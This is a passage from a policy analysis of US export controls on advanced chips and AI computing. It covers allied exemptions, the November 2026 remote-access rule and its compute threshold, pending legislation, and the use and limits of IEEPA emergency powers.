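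South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries. Within days it announced matching controls, and BIS added it in early March. BIS added Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April. The timing suggests that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to act quickly. But most of the countries already wanted to punish Russia and had prepared sanctions with the United States before the invasion, so the exemption probably did more to organize the coalition than to create it.

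BIS used a different design in October 2023, when it set a zero percent threshold for certain lithography machines intended for advanced chip production. The threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. According to a footnote in BIS's regulations, Japan listed the equipment on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024. Japan therefore qualified before the American rule existed, and the Netherlands qualified almost eleven months after the rule was issued. ASML could then apply to the Dutch government for licenses instead of to Washington.

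This exemption has two advantages for an ally. It takes effect when the ally acts, without a further decision by BIS. The Japanese and Dutch lists also apply to all destinations, so neither government had to name China as the target.

License Exception IEC, issued in September 2024, offers a different benefit. BIS imposed worldwide license requirements on certain quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing technologies, then excused exports of some or all of them to the eleven eligible countries. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes this combination as a new framework within the EAR.

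So the exception makes it easier for partners to buy from the United States but gives their firms no new freedom to sell to China. It is a modest benefit to a toolmaker with many Chinese customers and a greater one to a research group that shares quantum technology with American colleagues.

At first the exception mostly rewarded partners for controls they already had. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) noted that the eligible countries had already implemented harmonized controls. The EU's "500 series" followed in 2025, but the Russian veto had given the EU its own reason to act, so it is hard to say how much the American exception contributed.

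In December 2024, BIS closed a gap in its controls on chipmaking tools. An American company could not ship certain tools from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that it could sell the same tools from a plant abroad if no US persons took part. The December rule ended this with the new FDPR and the zero percent threshold for tools containing an American chip. BIS also applied a broader FDPR to 16 companies marked with footnote 5.

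BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. CSIS presents such exemptions as an incentive to harmonize controls and names South Korea and Singapore among the countries offered them, but the rule's list omitted both, along with Taiwan and Malaysia. Applied Materials has a factory in Singapore and Lam Research has one in Malaysia, so the rule closed off important export routes for American toolmakers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron remained subject to their home governments' rules.

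The Dutch extended their own controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. But Japan and the Netherlands received the exemption without matching the American limits on servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. Once an ally has the exemption, Washington has less leverage to get it to adopt the remaining controls. The MATCH Act's mandatory use of the FDPR is meant to restore that leverage.

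### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries by how freely they could receive AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the Diffusion Rule expanded the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) so that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would apply to covered chips anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights that a developer produced abroad on controlled chips, treating the data center as the "plant" that made them.

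Buyers in 18 top-tier countries faced few limits. These were ten EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Most other countries were in a middle tier and received allocations, while countries under an American arms embargo faced the strictest treatment. The Biden administration offered to double a middle-tier country's allocation if it aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, but the rule set no clear test for joining the top tier.

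Seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were therefore in a lower tier than the other members. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the European Commission thought the rule would damage American relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. BIS abandoned enforcement two days before companies had to comply, so allied governments never had to decide whether to tighten their controls in response.

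BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same measure that restricted remote access to AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the measure also requires licenses for certain chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion heightened in these countries and may add others.

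According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement does not apply when the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Because this exemption depends on who owns the recipient, a government cannot obtain it for local companies by tightening its own controls.

### Joining the controls or avoiding American parts

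Supporters of broad jurisdiction can point to South Korea in 2022 and the Netherlands in 2024. In each case, the ally adopted a control and its companies were exempted from an American one. The exemption also lets a cautious minister argue at home that American law would restrict the sales anyway, and that a national license keeps the decision with their own government.

Critics expect companies to remove American content instead. Bauer and Pandya, in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, warn that unilateral controls push foreign firms, especially chip companies, to seek alternatives to American components. The financial motive is strong, since Chinese factories provided 26.3% of ASML's revenue in 2023. *Out of Control* adds that a factory owner who buys American equipment risks new limits on sales years later, even for simple products. Commercial satellites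 are the usual precedent, because European makers responded to strict American controls by offering models without American parts.

The example of the invented deposition machine suggests that the threshold for American content affects what manufacturers do. At 25%, a manufacturer can avoid American jurisdiction by replacing a few parts, so it has a reason to replace them. At zero, replacing a few parts doesn't help, because the FDPR covers nearly every chip. The manufacturer would need chips from factories that use no American-derived equipment, which is close to impossible today. But anyone who built such a supply chain would gain much more from it than at 25%, and China is already trying to build one.

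If an exemption means a Dutch toolmaker needs no American license, the company has little reason to replace an American chip. It may still do so if it expects BIS to withdraw the exemption.

Exemptions have probably worked best when an ally could earn them by adopting a specific control it was already willing to consider. South Korea had a clear path to an exemption in 2022, and the lithography rule gave the Netherlands one. The Diffusion Rule ranked friendly governments but did not specify how most of them could move up. The evidence that firms are removing American content from their products is mostly an argument about their incentives, and doing so for advanced chip tools would take years. The possibility is still a serious drawback, because a joint regime would also have to last for years.

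### What a statute could add

Since BIS did all of this by regulation, a new law that only authorized the FDPR would mainly reduce legal doubt. The Iran statute shows how Congress could draft one. It identifies the covered technology by control list category, so BIS can update the technical details without a new vote. It exempts food, medicine and some communications items, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce waive the requirements in the national interest after reporting to four congressional committees. Its authority ends in April 2031.

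However, that statute has no exemption for countries with equivalent controls. An ally would have to rely on the waiver or on exclusions written by BIS. For a chip regime, Congress could entitle partners to an exemption, so that the American license requirement ends when a partner adopts the agreed control. It could also require BIS to notify and consult the partner before restoring the requirement. Allied companies would then have more reason to keep buying American parts.

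"Equivalent" would be difficult to define. The lithography rule requires only that the exporting country list the machine, which is easy to check. But a government could list a machine and then approve every sale to China, or refuse new sales while letting its engineers maintain the old machines. A stricter test could compare refusal policies and servicing rules, though partners would then have to share licensing information and accept American judgments about their decisions.

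Congress would also need to leave some details to BIS. In 2022 BIS could add South Korea to the list of exempt countries within days because no statute named those countries. If a law set the conditions for exemption and let BIS maintain the list, BIS could still act that quickly, and allies would have a firmer assurance than they have now.

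## End-use rules and rented computing power

ECRA covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Renting computing power delivers no item to the customer, so for years BIS largely did not regulate remote access. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress to pass a bill. Much of the rule's effect depends on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where data centers rent chips to Chinese customers.

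### How renting escaped the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) advised a company in January 2009 that the EAR did not apply to cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). It took the same position in 2014 on applications that customers use online without downloading.

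This advice mattered little for AI until BIS restricted the chips themselves. In October 2023 it began requiring a license to ship advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not say whether a data center that only rented its chips to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers may have sent some of those chips on to China, so the import figures do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

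In 2025 BIS warned that giving Chinese companies access to chips for training AI models could require a license if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Ordinary commercial training seemed to remain lawful.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would define remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network connection, away from the item's location. The definition would apply only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add remote access to ECRA's provisions on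 policy, licensing, penalties and enforcement, so BIS could require licenses for it and penalize both the customer and the provider.

The bill goes well beyond AI chips, since ECRA's "items" include software. Baker McKenzie expects the bill to cover programs that customers use online as well as rented hardware. It would also apply to machines inside the United States, so a company in Shanghai would be getting remote access whether it rented chips in a data center in Virginia or Malaysia.

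The bill's definition of a foreign person names no country, although Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill during the House debate as covering people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. A Dutch university is also a foreign person, and only the secretary's judgment about risk would keep it outside the controls. The bill also covers negligent access, so careless companies could face civil penalties, but it does not lower the standard of intent for crimes.

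The bill gives BIS a power but doesn't require it to use that power. The text sets no deadline for a rule, although Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said the bill "demands that the administration act". Commerce would only have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effects. The bill doesn't require Commerce to consult allies, and it doesn't exempt countries that adopt similar controls.

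As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law. The Senate Banking Committee has had it since January, along with a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is a version that the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, offered in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* names three chip measures that congressional leaders cleared for the final defense package in December, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, but not the remote access bill. If the Senate does not pass that bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

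The AI OVERWATCH Act's narrower definitions would limit any remote-access clause in it. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June covers specified chips and computers and other products that contain them. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers. A remote-access control with this scope would suit an agreement about AI chips, because it would not also cover the engineering software that allied companies use online. But it could not replace the House bill's general authority over software and other technology.

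### The threshold in the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule's main provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR.

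Under section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a license if they know the hardware is going to a data center that serves certain companies above a set volume. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Knowledge includes awareness that the hardware is highly likely to be going to such a data center. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

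The volume threshold is an "aggregate total processing performance" of 12 million, which is the sum of the control lists' performance score (TPP) across all the chips that covered companies can use. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A data center therefore crosses the threshold when it provides its 758th H100 to Chinese customers (12 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96). The National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware.

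| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack, with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. The new limit is also small by the standards of AI training. A company training a model on 758 H100s, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed, would perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control AI models.

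An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several data centers if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads as one system. For example, an operator might rent out 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Singapore to Chinese companies. Each site is below the threshold, but if they are linked, the total is 12.67 million and the operator needs a license. The rule seems less effective against a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, because the threshold applies to a data center and not to a customer. Training one large model that way would be difficult, but the company could run smaller models for its users.

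The rule also has a gap inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not reach chips in domestic data centers. An American company could therefore serve a Chinese customer from Virginia without a license, while a Malaysian operator would need one to serve the same customer. The American company would also need a license if it used a data center in Malaysia, because section 744.24 has no exception for American owners.

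### Who must check and when

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a chip exporter must obtain information on how a foreign data center screens its clients, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

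The checks also cover what clients do with AI models. If a Singaporean startup with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Beijing, the rule treats the computing power as provided "for" the Chinese company. The same applies if a client supplies models to such a company, which a chip seller would find hard to discover.

The duty continues after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. A data center in Kuala Lumpur that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks would need a license before it rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License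 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn recipients about the requirement.

Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the parties report the arrangement to BIS. For example, a Chinese shopping site could keep renting chips to recommend products but not to write advertisements. Since the same chips can do both, BIS will depend on data center operators to know which programs their customers run.

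In the five countries where chip shipments now need a license, including Malaysia and Singapore, tighter national controls could at least help an application succeed. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export control status for their country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

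Some friendly countries face problems over chip manufacturing rather than rented computing power. The rule makes it harder for foreign chip factories to treat a customer's advanced chip design as uncontrolled. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. But Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

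### An old control or a new power

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because BIS now regulates a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. Members of Congress seem to have believed the same. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Amo said that current law does not explicitly cover such access.

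BIS has its strongest argument when someone ships new chips, because it is then licensing the chip rather than the computing service, and ECRA lets it control items by end use. The 2009 opinion does not really contradict this, because it concerned companies that provide computing capacity, not companies that sell the hardware.

Chips already in a data center are a harder case, and the rules could plausibly be read either way. BIS can argue that an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use, which is how it has long applied the EAR. A data center owner could reply that a new customer does not change the chips' use, because they still run programs for paying customers.

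The 90-day deadline appears to have the weakest legal basis. If a data center has served the same Chinese company since 2025, continuing to serve it involves no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the required license would lift. Operators may comply anyway, since few would risk losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips.

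BIS also claims that part of the prohibition is not new. In its view, the October 2023 control always covered chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company that was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data center's computing power, and companies that broke the rule should report themselves. This 50% test and the new threshold can each catch data centers that the other misses. If a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the company has 60% of the computing power, but its share is about 9.5 million, which is below the new threshold. If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 2,000 to a Chinese company, the company has only 20% of the computing power, but its share is about 31.7 million, well over the threshold.

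Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center deals contestable. The words "for an entity" can be read the way BIS reads them. But companies had the 2009 and 2014 opinions to rely on, and American courts are reluctant to uphold penalties when an agency gave no fair notice that the conduct was illegal. Punishing rentals from 2024 would therefore be riskier for BIS than refusing to license new shipments. ECRA's limits on court review also protect a license refusal much better than a penalty.

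Although BIS has already acted, the Remote Access Security Act would still settle the agency's authority over existing services and let it regulate data centers inside the United States. The Act would not validate penalties for past rentals, because nothing in its text makes the new authority retroactive.

### AI models and published information

Renting chips and obtaining a trained model are both ways to benefit from American AI without importing hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not released the weights. Exports to any country needed a license unless an exception applied, and BIS would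 presume denial for most destinations. The November 2026 rule removed this control.

The ENFORCE Act would have given such controls a firmer legal basis. House members introduced it in May 2024 to amend ECRA so that BIS could control AI systems whose abilities might seriously threaten national security, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. It would also have let BIS require licenses for Americans who help foreigners develop such systems. The existing US-persons power does not clearly allow BIS to do this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

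Exclusions for published information limit what any of these measures could do. The EAR generally do not apply to information and software that anyone can freely obtain, and the Diffusion Rule did not control openly released models. ECRA's exemption for informational materials is another obstacle, and the ENFORCE Act's sponsors wanted to remove it for AI. The Remote Access Security Act would preserve the exemption and extend it to remote access.

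The First Amendment could also protect some releases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code. The government may still regulate protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. Model weights are also less like ordinary expression than source code is, because a training process produces them and people cannot read them. Requiring a license to publish weights would still invite a serious legal challenge. A limit on renting chips would be easier to defend because it restricts the use of a machine rather than publication.

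Computing power seems a better starting point for a joint regime than model weights, because governments can count chips and inspect the buildings that house them, whereas anyone can copy published weights. Controls on unreleased models may still be worth having, but the United States would need its partners to agree on which abilities are dangerous. The compute threshold that BIS used in 2025 was only a rough substitute for that judgment.

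### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Both governments have accepted the November rule in practice. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade ministry was in talks with Washington, and Malaysia had promised to tell data center operators not to host or serve companies the United States had blacklisted.

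Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data center and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit in investment that it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, six months of disruption to data centers and the postponement of a quarter of construction could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to evade them. Wong also offered to help American officials carry out checks. Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's reported sales, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, and the government says it tracks how its data centers use the chips. A joint control would need this information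 about chip use, which Washington cannot easily collect alone.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports a complaint from Singapore's home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with the ministry's investigations, despite repeated requests. It also says that Singaporean operators need licenses to buy chips, while American cloud companies are exempt. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months.

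China could penalize data centers for complying with the remote access rule. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, note that China warned in May 2025 that companies following US restrictions on Huawei chips might break its law against foreign sanctions. It could take the same view of the remote access rule.

Malaysia and Singapore are helping the United States enforce an American rule that neither has adopted as its own. BIS could change the rule or trade it away, and their operators have to obtain licenses from BIS. This is quicker than negotiating a joint control, but it gives the two governments little say over the threshold or the list of restricted customers.

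### What another government could copy

The 12 million threshold is easy to copy because the EU and the United States already use TPP in their chip controls. The customer test is harder to copy because it depends on a US list of countries under arms embargo, and a government that trades heavily with China may not want to adopt a list that includes China. Such a government could instead require licenses for all foreign customers above the threshold and then approve the ones it trusts. This would create more paperwork, but ministers could say that the law does not single out China.

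Another government would also need a different legal basis. BIS's rule depends on the United States keeping jurisdiction over a chip after its sale. Malaysia would not need that theory to regulate a data center on its own territory, and it could make customer checks a condition of operating there. If a Japanese or Dutch company ran a data center in a third country, its home government's power to require those checks would depend on whether Japanese or Dutch export law covers services.

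The Remote Access Security Act would offer other countries a clearer model than the BIS rule does, because it treats remote access as an activity that a government can license. Other legislatures could use the same concept without copying America's claims over foreign-made chips. The Act would also let BIS apply the same threshold to data centers in the United States. Until BIS does so, Malaysia and Singapore have good reason to say that the controls protect American cloud companies as well as American security.

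The bill could still cause friction with allies because its definition covers every foreign person, and they would have to rely on BIS's assurance that it would not use the power against their companies. Congress could reduce that worry by exempting data centers in countries that apply equivalent customer checks and let partners verify them. Malaysia and Singapore would then have something to gain from writing their own rules, which they do not under the current arrangement.

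## Emergency powers as a substitute for export control law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers much of what ECRA leaves out, including payments and many services, and a president can invoke it in a day. Before ECRA, it kept American dual-use controls in force. It works well for a coalition responding to a crisis, but a joint regime meant to last for decades would need a firmer legal basis.

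### From a declared emergency to a ban

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to narrow the powers that presidents had been using under the Trading with the Enemy Act. To use it, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The president must also consult Congress beforehand where possible and report to it every six months, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024).

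The declaration lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit foreign dealings, including exports, imports, transfers and the use of property. A foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property, and the person or the property must be under American jurisdiction.

The phrase "any interest" is broad. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Virginia data center, the American operator owns them, but the government could argue that the customer's contractual right to use them counts as an interest. The word "property" is more limiting. Brookings' *IEEPA and Its Limits* discusses a late 2024 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against sanctions on software run by Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The court reasoned that the self-executing code was not property because nobody could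 own or control it, but chips, factories and bank balances plainly are property.

An emergency ends after a year unless the president notifies Congress that it will continue. Presidents usually give this notice. By January 2024 they had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, of which 39 were still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis. Casey and colleagues put the average length at nearly nine years.

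Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents normally need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's approval, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. Allies therefore face little risk that an emergency control will expire by accident and a greater risk that a president will revoke it.

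The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994, also bars the president from using IEEPA to block trade in publications, films, photographs, news feeds and other "informational materials". It does not protect materials already under certain controls related to weapons proliferation or terrorism. The amendment's list of examples is open-ended, so an AI developer could argue that published model weights qualify. The developer could make the same argument under ECRA.

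### Running controls without an export control act

When the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency, citing the "unusual and extraordinary" threat of what other countries might do with unrestricted access to American technology. President Clinton had used the same reasoning in 1994. Congress could have removed the threat at any time by renewing the act.

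Licensing continued much as before, but enforcement was weaker. The maximum penalties under IEEPA were at first well below those in the 1979 act, and companies could come to see them as a cost of doing business. Commerce's enforcement agents lost their own authority to make arrests, carry firearms and execute search warrants, so they had to be specially deputized as US marshals. In October 2007 Congress raised the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

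The 1979 act specifically protected the confidentiality of information in license applications, but IEEPA did not. By early 2000 the Commerce Department was defending two lawsuits from people who wanted licensing records released. This lack of protection would matter in any joint regime, because an ally deciding whether to share its own companies' applications would want to know that an American court could not order their disclosure.

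Some companies accused of joining foreign boycotts argued that IEEPA gave Commerce no power to enforce its anti-boycott rules. None of these challenges had succeeded by early 2000, but each took up government time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) reports that many supporters of a new statute, whether they wanted looser or tighter controls, thought reliance on IEEPA left the system open to legal challenge. This reliance also had a diplomatic drawback, because American officials were urging former Soviet and Warsaw Pact countries to pass strong export control laws while the United States had none in force.

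Congress came close to replacing the 1979 act in September 2001, when the Senate passed a new one by 85 votes to 14. A House committee had already added 35 amendments to its version, which the Bush administration opposed, and the bill never reached a final vote. The emergency orders probably made this failure easier to tolerate. Exporters could still get licenses, so neither supporters of more trade nor supporters of tighter security had to compromise.

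ECRA restored the agents' police powers in 2018 and raised the maximum civil penalty to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. It did not end the emergency declared in 2001, which President Trump extended for another year in August 2025 in a letter to Congress, published as the White House's *House Document 119-80* (2025). The White House concluded that the emergency had to continue because ECRA had left some of the old act's sanctions provisions in place but required the president to carry them out under IEEPA.

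### Services, payments and people

ECRA mainly controls items, while IEEPA can cover a transaction in which no controlled item moves. The Treasury used IEEPA in September 2022 to stop Americans from supplying quantum computing services to Russia. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told the Brookings session that presidents had also used it to restrict data transfers and investment in China.

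President Trump's Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 applies these powers to information technology that Americans buy. The Secretary of Commerce can prohibit a transaction in technology or services from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if the transaction poses an undue risk, such as sabotage. In June 2024 BIS used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to American customers or updating the copies they already had. The order protects American networks and does not restrict exports, but the Kaspersky ban shows that Commerce can use IEEPA to stop a continuing service.

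A proposed rule on foreign cloud customers comes closer to an export control. Trump ordered work on it in January 2021, and BIS published it in January 2024. American cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts linked to particular foreigners or countries if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

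This approach could help with data centers inside the United States, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 does not cover. A company in Virginia that had to identify its Chinese customers could also tell BIS how much computing power they rented. Identity checks alone would not limit that amount, but they would supply the information needed to enforce a limit.

Emergency measures can also be easily undone, as one part of the proposal shows. BIS wanted cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. That requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

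IEEPA could also resolve the doubts about restricting American engineers who maintain tools in Chinese chip factories. A president could declare an emergency over China's advanced chipmaking, or perhaps rely on the one behind the 2023 outbound investment order, and prohibit Americans from servicing specified machines. The factory's Chinese owner would have the foreign property interest that IEEPA requires. Unlike BIS's current requirement, the ban would not depend on a link to weapons of mass destruction.

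Such an order would not directly cover a Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company. Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions official, told the Brookings session that sanctions are not directly enforceable even against the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. But if a Dutch toolmaker charges a Chinese factory in dollars, the money will usually pass through an American bank, and the government can forbid the bank to process it. The toolmaker could respond by charging in euros. Brooks-Rubin considered this use of the dollar a form of overreach that might discourage people from using the currency.

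### The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs.

The government had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the word is broad and covers controlling or directing by rule. But the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. The other verbs in IEEPA describe ways to sanction foreigners or control Americans who deal with them, and none of them raises revenue.

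Roberts also argued that if "regulate" in IEEPA included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional. IEEPA applies the verb to "importation or exportation", and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Export bans themselves seem safe after this ruling. A president can base them on IEEPA's verbs "prevent" or "prohibit" rather than "regulate", and Roberts cited earlier trade bans as ordinary uses of the statute. The law firm Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* reads the opinion as leaving "regulate" to cover the controls and restrictions typical of emergency sanctions. However, the justices declined to define the full extent of the power.

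A very broad order on services might also be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive powers of great economic and political significance. Roberts and two other justices relied partly on this doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. If a president required a license for every foreign customer of every American cloud company, the companies could invoke the doctrine.

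They would have trouble finding five votes. Three of the justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters did not think it should apply to foreign affairs in this way. Roberts stressed that taxation belongs to Congress and left open how the doctrine would apply to other powers over foreign affairs. A ban on servicing specified chip tools would be even easier to defend, because it is narrow and resembles existing sanctions.

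The constitutional ban on export taxes could affect chip licenses that require a payment, such as those for Nvidia's H20 sales to China. If a court regarded such a payment as a tax, IEEPA could not authorize it, and neither could ECRA or any other statute.

The ruling removes one means of putting pressure on allies. In August 2025 Trump put an additional tariff on India for importing Russian oil. The law firm Willkie considers such "secondary tariffs" exceptionally vulnerable to legal challenge after the ruling. A president who wanted to threaten tariffs on Dutch imports because ASML was selling machines to China would need a different statute, and the other tariff statutes generally require an investigation or limit the tariff's size or duration. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that American law has to impose such limits because international trade law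 no longer reliably does.

### Whether allies can rely on an emergency

Allies have reason to be cautious about other emergency measures because the tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements and changed quickly. In April 2025 Trump raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day. An ally that had agreed to match an American emergency control would have little protection if a president changed that control as quickly. The ruling does not prevent a president from changing an export ban or a restriction on services in this way.

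When a president ends an emergency, the authority for future controls under it also ends, unless another emergency or statute supports them. BIS can withdraw an ECRA regulation quickly too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but ECRA would remain in force, along with its licensing system and its instruction to seek allied cooperation.

Using IEEPA can also turn a limited technology control into part of a sanctions dispute. Japan and the Netherlands have avoided naming China in their control lists, but this would achieve less if their restrictions matched US controls based on a declaration that China had created a national emergency. Either government might support the control but not the declaration, and China would have a clearer reason to retaliate.

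Defenders of emergency powers can reply that a coalition in a crisis needs speed more than permanence. If China blockaded Taiwan, the United States and its allies might want to stop payments, software support and factory maintenance within days. Congress probably could not pass a new statute that quickly, and ECRA does not clearly cover all of these activities. Allies that shared the alarm would probably care less about the legal basis.

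This argument is good for services and payments but weaker for goods, because ECRA was fast enough for the Russia export rules of February 2022. Speed also matters less for peacetime controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, because the governments have been negotiating over them for years and need commitments that will outlast an election.

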